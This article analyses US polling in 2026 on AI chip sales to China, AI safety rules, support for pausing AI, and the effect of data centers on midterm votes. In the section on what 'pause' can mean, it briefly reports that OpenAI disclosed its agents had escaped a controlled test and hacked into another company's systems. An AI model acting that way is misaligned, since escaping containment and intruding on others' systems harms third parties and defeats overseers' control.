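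American Compass tested support for restrictions more severely. YouGov interviewed its respondents from 1 to 5 May and matched them to a model of registered voters, so they are probably similar to the people in the November poll, although the think tank calls them "Americans". They read the case for selling AI chips to China, including the strategic advantage, and the case against, then chose whether to sell or prohibit. The arguments were not perfectly balanced, since only the case against included a reply to the other side (that China would never let an American company control its market anyway). The wording is still the most favourable to sales in any of these polls.

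Next, American Compass offered everyone a compromise in which China could buy chips a year or two behind the best. Both supporters and opponents of sales could switch to this option. After that, 58% wanted to prohibit all sales of AI chips, 33% would sell only less advanced ones, and 9% would sell the most advanced. American Compass published only these combined groups, so the share that first chose to prohibit sales could be anywhere from 58% to 91%, depending on how many of the 33% switched from that answer.

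These results can support two quite different headlines. Respondents opposed selling Nvidia's best chips, such as the Blackwell line, by 91% to 9%. But the H200 more or less fits the description of the compromise. If respondents thought of it that way, 42% would have allowed the sales that the administration approved, and 58% would have banned them. This is still a majority against the policy, but a much narrower one than 64% to 15%.

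The 58% had heard the opposing case and turned down a compromise, and they still wanted a ban with no end date. That is probably better evidence of firm opposition to chip sales than the support for a pause in the November poll. They weren't hostile to trade with China in general, either. In the same survey, 66% of respondents wanted Trump to seek a deal with Xi that would increase economic cooperation, and 12% wanted a hard line. Even among those who took the confrontational position on every test of hawkishness, 55% preferred cooperation.

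Older evidence points the same way. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 63% of voters thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. The question was about models, not the chips that train them, but the result suggests that most voters already disliked the idea of giving China advanced AI more than two years before the Demand Progress poll.

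All three sponsors favour tighter limits on chip sales. Searches found no poll on the subject sponsored by a group that wants to sell or by one without a position. A trade association might well get a majority for "allowing American companies to compete in China under strict government licenses", and that wording would be no more misleading than some of the questions above.

### Whether the scandal changed opinion

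The scandal didn't create the majority for restrictions, which had shown up in May and June with several different wordings. It may have enlarged that majority, but the figures can't show whether it did. Any difference between the May or June result and the November one is a sum of several things:

difference between polls = real change in opinion + effect of wording and question order + differences between the samples + chance

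The June and November results were both 64%, but opinion could still have changed a lot between the two polls. Chance alone could produce a gap of about 5 points between polls of this size, and the Iraq question shows that a difference in wording can produce one of 25 points. If the November wording was easier to agree with than the June wording, opinion might have moved toward Nvidia while the percentage stayed the same. If the June wording was easier to agree with, the scandal might have raised support for a pause by 10 points without changing the result.

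Two polls on Huang's return, taken within a week of each other, gave very different results. YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang* (2026), based on interviews from 27 to 30 November, found that 19% of Americans approved of Trump's involvement in the reinstatement and 60% disapproved. Rasmussen Reports' *Nvidia Scandal* found that 32% of 1,121 likely voters surveyed on 30 November and 1 December thought the administration was justified in pushing for Huang's return and 48% did not. The margin against Trump was 41 points in the first poll and 16 in the second. Opinion can't have changed that much in a weekend, so the difference must come mostly from the wording, the sample and the survey method, since Rasmussen polls likely voters by telephone and online.

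A pollster could measure the effect of the scandal by repeating an old question exactly. YouGov, which conducted the May survey, could put the same two-step question to a new sample or, better, to the same people. It could also have a random half of the sample read about Megaspeed before answering the question on chip sales. That would show how much a reminder of the scandal changes answers, though most people may already have it in mind.

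A party breakdown of the November poll would also help a little. Before the scandal, Republicans usually supported restrictions the most. In May, 67% of Republicans wanted to prohibit all chip sales to China, compared with 50% of Democrats, and in June Republicans were 18 points more likely to support the MATCH Act. The scandal then gave Democrats a new reason to oppose the sales and Republicans a reason to defend a president under attack. If Democrats supported the pause much more than Republicans did, the most likely explanation would be that many voters were responding to Trump and Nvidia, and not only to the idea of China getting the chips.

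## Whether the poll shows support for pausing AI

No reported question was about stopping AI development, although the Daily Caller News Foundation's story on the poll said that Americans want to "hit pause" on AI. The only pause in the published results is the chip sales pause, which 64% of voters supported. The question on AI policy was about who should be in charge of safety. In response, 72% said that the government should set safety rules for AI, and 11% said that companies should decide when their models are safe to release. The other 17% presumably weren't sure.

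The headline of Demand Progress Education Fund's press release mentions only chip sales. The full questionnaire may contain a question about pausing AI, but the group campaigns for AI regulation and would have had good reason to publicise strong support for a pause. YouGov Blue probably either didn't ask about one or found less support than the group had hoped for.

The 72% is a large majority, but the alternative was as unattractive as letting Nvidia investigate itself. Voters who preferred outside auditors or an industry standards body had no suitable answer. In December 2025 Fox News asked voters to choose who should oversee AI from a longer list. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. So 61% chose some part of government, which isn't far below 72%. But only 35% chose Congress or the president, and the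 industry's share was more than twice what it was in the November poll.

In a later Fox poll, people could give responsibility to more than one body. According to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. Many voters apparently want the government and the companies to share responsibility, but respondents to the November question had to pick one.

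### What "pause" can mean

Someone who wants to pause AI could have at least five policies in mind.

| Policy | What it would restrict | What developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development | the pace at which companies build stronger models | keep building them |
| Safety rules | how companies build, secure or sell models | build and release any model that complies |
| Tests before release | when customers get a new model | train stronger models and use them internally |
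| A halt to data center construction | new buildings for AI chips | keep training models in existing data centers, or abroad |
| An AI pause | the training of more powerful systems | sell and use the models they already have |

A person can reasonably want one of these and reject another. A family living next to a proposed data center may object to the noise and have no opinion about the models. A truck driver who expects AI to take his job might want slower development but gain nothing from a safety test, because a perfectly safe self-driving truck would still replace him. Someone who fears losing control of AI might think that tests before release come too late. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* recounts that OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. A rule about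 releases would not have covered this, because it happened during the company's own testing. Other people want strict rules because they like AI and think the public will accept it only if somebody checks it.

Politicians separate these policies too. When Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI development, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed out that she was leading the House bill for a data center moratorium but declined to comment on halting the technology itself. Representative Ro Khanna said he supported a pause on data center construction in three states (Axios, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). In March, lawmakers in about a dozen states were considering construction bans lasting from a few months to several years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described Florida's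 Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as backing privacy rules, limits on AI in mental health care and insurance decisions, and measures to control data centers, none of which would stop anyone from training a stronger model.

Other people want several of the policies at once. William Lawrence, a Democratic House candidate in Michigan, called for a pause on both AI models and data center construction. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. As a separate measure, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that surpass human intelligence, according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

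Advocates sometimes blur the differences. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from a consumer advocacy group, summarises dozens of polls as showing that voters of both parties support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". That description would cover both voters who want companies to label deepfakes and voters who want to shut the companies down. The Daily Caller News Foundation, whose politics differ from Public Citizen's, treated the 72% in much the same way in its story.

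### Opinions about speed

In a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be for the government. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the centre's own summary, gives the most prominence to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, which about eight in ten adults called extremely or very important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they never had to trade one off against another. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape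 human control, so an engineer who thinks the labs are already handling the problem could give the same answer as someone who wants to close them.

Concern about speed was just as common in February, before most of the year's alarming news about AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% weren't sure. Excluding people who weren't sure raises Pew's 63% to 75% but barely changes AP-NORC's figure, because almost everyone in its poll gave an opinion. Concern may therefore have fallen a little. But people without a view often pick the middle answer when they have to choose, which could explain the difference.

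Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,035 adults for Politico in April, and 44% said AI was developing too quickly, according to Newsmax's *Poll: Voters Wary of AI, Crypto as Super PACs Surge* (2026). That is 19 points lower than Pew's result from two months earlier, a gap far too large to be chance. Newsmax doesn't list the other answers, so the cause could be the options Public First offered or the people it reached.

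People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting any particular policy. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults asked something closer to a policy question, which was whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. The Straits Times reports that 55% said good, 13% said bad, and the remaining third weren't sure or didn't answer. The interviews ended on 20 September, shortly after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business all said it was time to slow down, and 69% of respondents had followed that news. Respondents could therefore have supported a slowdown because they distrusted AI companies or because the heads of those companies had recommended it.

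CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely. This is probably the best evidence against reading a general wish for caution as a wish to halt AI. It isn't conclusive, because an AI pause would be temporary, and some people who chose "slow" might regard a year-long pause as a way of slowing down.

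The age differences in these polls also suggest that speed and regulation are separate issues for many voters. In the AP-NORC poll, adults under 30 were more concerned than those over 60, and in Fox's December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to prefer careful development to rapid advancement. But in Fox's May poll, 69% of voters under 30 called regulation extremely or very urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. The younger voters were also 22 points less likely to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The sample of 1,002 must have included few people under 30, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but younger Americans seem more eager to slow AI down and less eager for the government to regulate it.

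### Government rules and safety tests

The most detailed polling on rules comes from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which surveyed 2,509 adults nationally. The results in Program for Public Consultation (2026) include:

- 80% for a new federal agency that would monitor AI programs, define best practices and enforce regulation
- 78% for making AI programs that take critical decisions about people pass a government-designed test before use
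- 74% for letting the government audit such programs when they are already in use
- 77% for an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs

The programme published these figures in July 2026, but the national interviews took place in February. It also surveyed 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts in May and June. Overall support for the agency ranged from 75% to 83% across these places, and support was at least 66% among Republicans and 76% among Democrats in all of them.

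The programme chose topics on which earlier surveys had already found agreement between the parties, so finding it again adds little. It also drew its samples from opt-in panels, which have the same weaknesses as YouGov's. The test is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only programs that help make decisions such as those on insurance claims, loans and hiring. It is meant to check for bias, privacy and security problems, and compliance with regulations. A model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but that nobody used for such decisions, wouldn't have to be tested.

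An earlier poll that Demand Progress publicised included a broader version of the November question on safety rules, and 79% of voters wanted AI companies to prove their systems were safe before releasing them. In the same poll, 57% wanted more government oversight even if it meant slower progress. The two results concern different policies, so we can't attribute the whole 22-point gap to the mention of a drawback. But mentioning a drawback usually reduces support, and the November question didn't mention one.

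Several organisations without an obvious stake have asked about regulation in other ways. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done enough. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports responses to a question that offered a choice between strict and minimal regulation. In a poll published by Napolitan News Service (2026), the pollster Scott Rasmussen asked 1,000 registered voters which was riskier, limited regulation or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead.

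| Poll | Answer closer to regulation | Answer further from it |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 65%: government has done too little to regulate AI | not reported |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | 43%: limited regulation is the bigger risk | 33%: strict regulation is the bigger risk |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 80%: prioritise protecting the public | 19%: prioritise promoting innovation |
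| Rutgers University, August 2026 | 59%: regulate strictly because of the risks | 25%: regulate minimally to promote innovation |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 73%: ensure safe and responsible development | 23%: stay ahead of the rest of the world |
| Demand Progress, November 2026 | 72%: government sets safety rules | 11%: companies decide when models are safe |

The Fox and Reuters/Ipsos questions are about priorities, and someone who wants safe development could still expect companies to achieve it without new laws. The Annenberg and Rutgers questions are directly about regulation and drew smaller majorities. Their results are probably better estimates than the 72% of how many Americans want stricter rules, and compared with them, the November result looks slightly high but believable.

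Rasmussen's question was the only one on which regulation fell short of a majority, and even there it led by 10 points. Other questions drew majorities for regulation despite mentioning competition. Reuters/Ipsos offered staying ahead of the rest of the world as the alternative, and Fox's December question offered rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, which only two in ten voters chose. Rasmussen's question was tougher because it linked regulation itself to a possible Chinese victory, and almost a quarter of voters weren't sure how to answer. Oddly, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call limited regulation the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%, although with 1,000 respondents the gap could be chance.

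The industry's polling doesn't contradict any of this, mainly because it covered a different subject. In TechNet's November 2025 survey, 75% of registered voters wanted a single national policy on AI. The questionnaire has no item on whether AI should develop more slowly, whether companies should have to test their models, or how strict the national policy should be, so a voter who wanted a single policy could have wanted one far stricter than any state law.

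The questionnaire does show how an industry group can make the subject look different. TechNet asked voters how concerned they were that "other countries are moving faster than the United States" in AI, and 69% were very or somewhat concerned. The wording treats faster foreign progress as a fact, though 48% of the same voters had said the US was leading and only 25% had said China was. The question on national policy offered one alternative, "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and no option for being unsure. At first, 71% preferred the national policy. TechNet then asked about a dozen more questions, most of them containing arguments for national rules or against state ones, before repeating the original question and getting the 75% figure. The arguments had moved the result by only 4 points.

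TechNet also found that 55% of voters were very or somewhat optimistic that AI tools would have a positive effect on their own lives. A few months later, the Annenberg survey found that 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expected a negative one. These findings are compatible, because someone who finds a chatbot useful at work can still worry about AI's effect on everyone else. Searches in early December 2026 found no newer industry-sponsored poll on these questions, and voters' opinions may have changed after the warnings in September.

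Safety rules have majority support in almost every poll, including those by news organisations and universities, and in the exception, more people support them than oppose them. The November poll fits this pattern. An accurate headline would have been that most voters want the government to regulate AI, as they have for some time, not that they want a pause.

### Asking about an AI pause directly

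Some pollsters did ask about a pause in September 2026, when the idea was widely covered in the news. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% thought developers should pause AI to reduce risks, 31% thought development should continue and 22% didn't know.

Politico's question gave a reason for each option. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the same polling in six countries, one option was that AI is good enough now and development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was to continue for significant further benefits. The phrase "good enough" probably raised support for a pause a little, since it reassured people that they could keep the tools they already had. Support for a pause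 ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults in the US, Canada and Europe wanted a pause, but its own figures show a majority only in Britain.

In the American sample, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. At least 15% of adults therefore saw such a risk but didn't choose a pause. Some may have thought that a pause wouldn't work, that China would ignore it, or that a "moderate" risk was fairly small.

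Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found much higher support when it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% were in favour and 25% against. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and 63% among Republicans.

The news can't explain the 20-point difference between the two polls. Data for Progress released its results on 9 September, the day after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Politico's interviews came after several days of publicity about that warning, which should have raised support for a pause, but its figure was lower.

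Part of the difference comes from who was polled. Politico interviewed all adults and broke the results down by 2024 vote. Among respondents on the left, 58% supported a pause, as did 44% of those on the right. Only 13% of the left and 16% of the right didn't know, compared with 22% of the whole sample, so people who hadn't voted or had voted for neither main candidate must have been undecided more often. If the two groups of voters were about equal in size, roughly 51% of them wanted a pause and 34% wanted development to continue. Counting only these voters raises support for a pause by about 3 points, from a plurality to a very thin majority.

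Differences between the questions probably explain most of the remaining gap between the polls. Data for Progress asked respondents to accept or reject the pause together with a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October study by the communications firm Bryson Gillette in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Some of these voters may have supported the bill because of the ban. The bill's pause would also end once a regulator had set rules, so it might have appealed to the large majority who want rules. Politico's question had no such condition, and it mentioned the benefits people would be giving up.

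The Republican figures are a reason to be careful with the 68%. Although 63% of Republicans supported the bill, only about half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. It would be strange if more Republicans wanted to pause advanced AI development than thought it was moving too fast. The polls sampled different populations, and "about half" is imprecise, but some Republicans probably supported the bill because safety rules and a ban on uncontrollable machines sounded sensible.

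An older survey has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for an AI pause since 2023, reported in October 2025 that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety was proven, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Unless the institute put these questions to different people, more than a third of adults must have supported both. Many people probably say yes to any policy that sounds cautious, though those who supported both could have meant a pause first and slow development later. They may also have taken "until safety is proven" to mean something like the approval process for a new medicine, which is closer to a test before release than to a pause.

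Support for an AI pause therefore depends heavily on how the question is asked. It is strongest when the pause has a clear end and comes with safety rules, and weaker when respondents have to weigh it against the benefits of better AI. If YouGov Blue had asked its 1,000 voters about a pause in November, support anywhere from about half to about two-thirds would have been unsurprising. The Daily Caller News Foundation may well have been right that most voters would accept some kind of pause, but this poll does not show that.

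## Whether AI changed midterm votes

At least 42% of the voters in the Demand Progress poll said their opinions on AI, local data centers and big tech companies had affected how they voted on 3 November. Far more Democrats than Republicans or independents said so. This result is the main evidence for the claim that distrust of AI shaped many midterm votes, but it supports that claim less strongly than it appears to.

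The question combined three subjects, so the 42% could include a daily chatbot user who lives nowhere near a data center but is furious about what social media does to teenagers. It could also include someone who voted against a local politician over a noisy data center without thinking about AI at all. Opinions on these subjects only partly overlap. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, a CNN report on the final exit poll data, found that 88% of people who voted for Democratic House candidates would oppose a data center in their community, while 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society. At least 23% of these voters therefore opposed a local data center without expecting AI to do mostly harm.

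The question also doesn't show whether a vote changed, or in which direction. A lifelong Republican who switched parties over a data center could say the issue affected their vote. So could a lifelong Democrat who liked the party's candidate slightly more because of it, or an electrician who voted Republican because data centers bring work.

YouGov Blue asked about these votes 10 to 14 days after the election. The Nvidia scandal broke too late to influence anyone's vote, but it may have influenced what people remembered about their reasons. National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026) points out that voters sometimes misremember which candidate they chose in the previous election if the winner has disappointed them. They probably remember why they chose a candidate even less reliably.

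### The partisan gap

Demand Progress said that AI "isn't a partisan issue", although its own poll found a large gap between the parties. Both can be true, because Democrats and Republicans can agree about data centers but differ in how much the issue affects their votes.

Most voters in both parties oppose building data centers in their communities. In the August survey that Talking Points Memo reported, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans were opposed. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll from the middle of the year that found 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, said that data centers "don't have a partisan friend", in Pluribus News' *data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*.

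The gap in those figures is still 15 to 24 points, and it may have been growing. In a July Politico/Public First poll, 53% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters opposed data centers within three miles of their homes, compared with 33% of Trump voters, and opposition had grown faster among Democrats (Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*).

The parties' voters differ more in how they acted on this opinion. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. These voters could truthfully have told YouGov Blue that the issue had made no difference to their vote, while Democrats with the same opinion often had a candidate who was campaigning on it and could truthfully have said that it had.

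The partisan gap is also a reason to doubt that the issue changed many votes. Democrats were the most likely to report an influence, but their choice was also the least in doubt. The exit poll tables in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) show that 98% of them voted for the Democratic House candidate, and almost all would presumably have done so without the issue. Independents, who voted Democratic by 56% to 39%, had more room to be persuaded, but they reported an influence much less often. The main exception would be Democrats who would have stayed at home if not for the issue, but the poll didn't identify them, as far as the published results show.

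### What the exit polls asked

Half a dozen news organisations reported exit poll results on data centers from the same survey, so there is less evidence than the coverage suggests. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) explains that the research firm SSRS conducted the survey for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and Versant. SSRS interviewed registered voters in all 50 states, mostly between 22 October and 3 November, and combined a random sample with people from non-random sources. Nearly 80,000 people had answered when the first results came out, and the margin of error was 0.6 points.

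CNN reported that 23% of voters in this survey called AI data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. NBC's widely quoted 56% is the sum of those two figures. The question was about data centers, so it is a poor measure of how people felt about AI models or the companies that make them.

In the exit poll, 56% of voters called data centers a major or crucial factor, but only 42% told YouGov Blue that AI, data centers or big tech had affected their vote. The YouGov Blue question covered more subjects and seems to have set a lower bar, so its figure should have been higher. The most likely explanation is that the exit poll asked people to rate a series of issues, and most people say a serious problem matters to them when a pollster names it. For example, 90% of voters rated government corruption as major or crucial, and 89% said the same of the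 cost of living. Asking people whether an opinion affected their vote makes them think about their own decision, so a reflexive answer is harder to give. The two surveys also reached different people at different times, so some of the gap could come from the samples.

The "crucial" ratings separate the issues better. About half of voters called corruption crucial and about half said the same of the cost of living, twice as many as for data centers. Among people who voted for Democratic House candidates, Scripps News reports that 62% called corruption crucial and 59% the cost of living, but fewer than three in ten said the same of data centers. An opinion can be nearly unanimous in a party without being the reason for many of its votes. Among the same Democratic voters, 95% thought that the administration had gone too far on immigration enforcement, but only 28% called the issue crucial.

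The exit poll also asked voters to choose the country's top issue, but AI wasn't on the list, so the results don't show how many would have chosen it. About four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy.

The Daily Caller News Foundation's story on the Demand Progress poll got one of the exit poll's results backwards. It said that 66% of Democrats had called AI and data centers crucial to their vote. In fact, CNN had reported that 66% of the people who called the issue crucial voted for Democratic House candidates, while 31% voted for Republicans. The share of Democratic voters who called it crucial is a different number, and it follows from CNN's figures and the Democrats' share of the House vote, which was about 54% in ABC's tables:

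share of Democratic voters who called it crucial = (0.23 × 0.66) / 0.54 ≈ 28%

This agrees with CNN's "fewer than 3 in 10". The same calculation for Republican House voters, who were about 44% of the total, gives about 16%. The story therefore overstated the share of Democratic voters for whom the issue was crucial by more than a factor of two, and reported a minority as a large majority.

### How eight points can mean nothing

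*Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) put the Democrats' total three days after the election at 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century. ABC's tables imply that Democrats led the national House vote by about 10 points.

Voters who called data centers crucial contributed most of that lead, though the issue itself may not have caused it. A group's contribution is its share of the electorate multiplied by the gap between the parties within it. For these voters, this is 23% × (66 − 31), or about 8 points. The other 77% of voters contributed only about 2 points, so they must have split almost evenly.

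The arithmetic is correct, but it describes who held an opinion and not what the opinion did. Other groups in the same exit poll produce equally impressive numbers:

| Group | Share of voters | Democratic–Republican split | Contribution to the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called AI data centers crucial | 23% | 66–31 | 8 |
| Women | 53% | 58–40 | 10 |
| College graduates | 47% | 62–36 | 12 |
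| Called democracy the top issue | about 30% | about 80–20 | about 18 |
| All voters | 100% | about 54–44 | about 10 |

The groups overlap, and together they contribute almost five times the actual lead. Women account for nearly all of the lead by this method, but that does not mean being a woman changed 10 points' worth of votes in 2026. The result also depends heavily on which voters are counted. Trish reports that about two-thirds of the voters who called data centers a major or crucial factor were Democrats and a third were Republicans. If they voted for their own parties, this larger group contributed almost 19 points, nearly twice the lead.

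Working out how much the issue changed the result requires knowing how the same people would have voted without it:

change in the lead = 2 × net switches to the Democrats + net gain from turnout

Both quantities are percentages of all voters. A switch counts twice because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. The turnout term covers extra Democrats who voted and Republicans who stayed home, minus extra Republicans who voted and Democrats who stayed home.

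About 15% of all voters called data centers crucial and voted Democratic. If all of them would have voted Democratic anyway, the issue added nothing to the Democratic lead. If one in twenty of them would otherwise have voted Republican, it added about 1.5 points, assuming nobody switched the other way. The exit poll would show the same 66–31 split in both cases.

National Memo says that about 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat in 2026, compared with 5% in 2024, and that more of Trump's 2024 voters than Harris's stayed at home. Few Republicans therefore seem to have crossed over for any reason, let alone because of data centers. The issue could have had a bigger effect on independents or on disappointed Republicans who didn't vote. The crossover figure also probably misses some voters who switched, because people who leave a party often stop calling themselves members of it.

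### The August survey

The evidence closest to a test of cause and effect is a survey of 1,000 adults, which researchers described in an article for The Conversation that Talking Points Memo republished. They ran the survey in August, before the election could affect respondents' memories. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. In states with a Senate race, the split was 47% to 28%.

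Those figures alone are weak evidence that data centers changed votes, since Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers in the first place. If a third of the sample belonged to each party and a third were independents, the survey's rates of opposition would make 39% of opponents Democrats and 27% Republicans. If everyone in a party planned to vote for it and independents split evenly, Democrats would lead by 12 points among opponents even if no one chose a candidate because of data centers. That is about half of the 23-point lead that the researchers found.

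The researchers therefore controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics, in effect comparing people who were similar in those respects but disagreed about data centers. Opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic. This is better evidence than the exit poll's 66–31 split because it rules out the simplest explanation, that opponents were just people who were already Democrats. The article doesn't give the size of the remaining association, and it claims only that Republican links with the AI industry "may have" hurt the party.

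The controls can't show whether people decided to vote Democratic because of data centers, or decided to vote Democratic first and then adopted the party's position. The second is quite plausible. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centers, while Trump promoted them aggressively, saying people who didn't want one could live in "squalor". This gave voters who had already turned against Trump an easy cue about what to think. Party loyalty usually changes slowly, while Franklin called the backlash the fastest development he had seen in 15 years of Wisconsin polling. New opinions that match a long-held party loyalty often result from it.

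However, Republicans' opinions are hard to explain this way. About half of them opposed local data centers even though their president was telling them to welcome them. They must have had other reasons, which could have changed some votes.

A third possibility is that something else caused both the opposition and the vote. A person who distrusts big business or is angry about electricity bills might oppose data centers and prefer Democrats even without a strong ideology. Standard questions about party and ideology would only partly measure these attitudes.

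A post-election poll suggests, but does not establish, that the issue affected votes. Hart Research conducted it for Climate Power, a climate advocacy group that wants data centers to run on new clean energy. The group says voters in battleground districts favored neither party on AI data centers in August but preferred Democrats by 21 points by Election Day. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that 56% said Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people, while 20% disagreed.

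If the two polls asked the same question of similar people, something clearly changed between August and November, and advertising is the likely cause. Campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states, and Democrats accounted for $234 million of it. But voters could have learned from these ads which party opposed data centers without changing which party they supported. People who have just voted for a party also tend to prefer it on most issues. Climate Power has an interest in convincing Democrats that the issue wins elections, and it chose which results to release.

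The national exit poll was less favorable to the Democrats. Voters split over which party would handle AI better, and about half of those who voted for Democratic House candidates thought that neither party could. The exit poll question was about AI in general, while the Hart poll's was about data centers, and that poll covered only battleground districts. Even so, if the issue had pulled large numbers of voters toward the Democrats across the country, more of the party's voters would probably have trusted it on AI.

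Better evidence would come from interviewing the same people before and after the campaign, or from showing data center advertisements to a random half of a group and comparing how the two halves voted. Comparing places where companies had proposed data centers with similar places where they hadn't would also help. Aronoff makes a similar argument about New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where Democrats won unexpectedly, but we can't separate the effect of data centers from everything else that happened there by looking at one district.

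### Votes on the data centers themselves

On local ballots, people could vote on data centers without choosing a party. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict them, by an average margin of 49 points according to Trish. Strongly Republican Edgewater, Florida, approved a ban with 77% of the vote, and strongly Democratic Alhambra, California, approved one with 82%. The only measure to fail was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where construction had already started and local leaders argued that restrictions would reduce the town's revenue.

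Voters in 11 Ohio municipalities passed bans on data center construction, and seven more municipalities approved other rules, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Talking Points Memo's article makes these votes sound bigger than they were by describing an outright ban "in Ohio", as if it covered the whole state. Truthout counts measures in 13 states, while Trish and CNBC count 10. The places that voted weren't a random sample of the country, because a measure usually gets onto a ballot where opponents have already organised.

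The ballot measures are still the best evidence that opposition is real and crosses party lines, since people had to vote for an actual restriction. They don't show that the opposition helped Democratic candidates, and in some places they may have made it less likely to. A Republican in Edgewater could vote to ban data centers and still vote for Republicans in every race. In a town without a ballot measure, the same person could have expressed that opposition only by voting for a different candidate.

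### Ohio and Texas

In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers a central theme of his campaign against the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio", and billboards sent people to a website that blamed him for the state's 226 data centers. In a memo earlier in the year, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had called data centers an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and the biggest problem in the race. The memo is fairly good evidence that the issue was hurting Husted, because the committee had its own polling and no reason to overstate the success of Brown's strategy, but it only shows what strategists believed months before the vote.

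Brown won Ohio by 50% to 45%, a lead of about 223,000 votes with nearly all counted. If about one in 20 of Brown's voters had chosen Husted instead, Husted would have won. Data centers could therefore have decided the race even if the issue swayed only a small share of voters.

A rough comparison with 2024 shows no sign of an extra swing from the data center issue on top of the national one. Brown lost Ohio's other Senate seat by 3.6 points in 2024, so the margin improved by 8 to 9 points. Over the same period, the national House vote moved from a Republican lead of 2.6 points to a Democratic lead of about 10, a shift of 12 to 13 points. Brown therefore gained less than Democrats did nationally, despite running one of the country's best-known campaigns against data centers. But Brown had less room to improve after running well ahead of the party in 2024, and a cryptocurrency group spent $55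 million against the campaign.

Texas elected Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium on data center construction, to replace Governor Greg Abbott. Abbott had called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, then announced in 2026 that the state would stop issuing new permits. Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* notes that Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate, also changed position. Paxton lost to the Democrat James Talarico.

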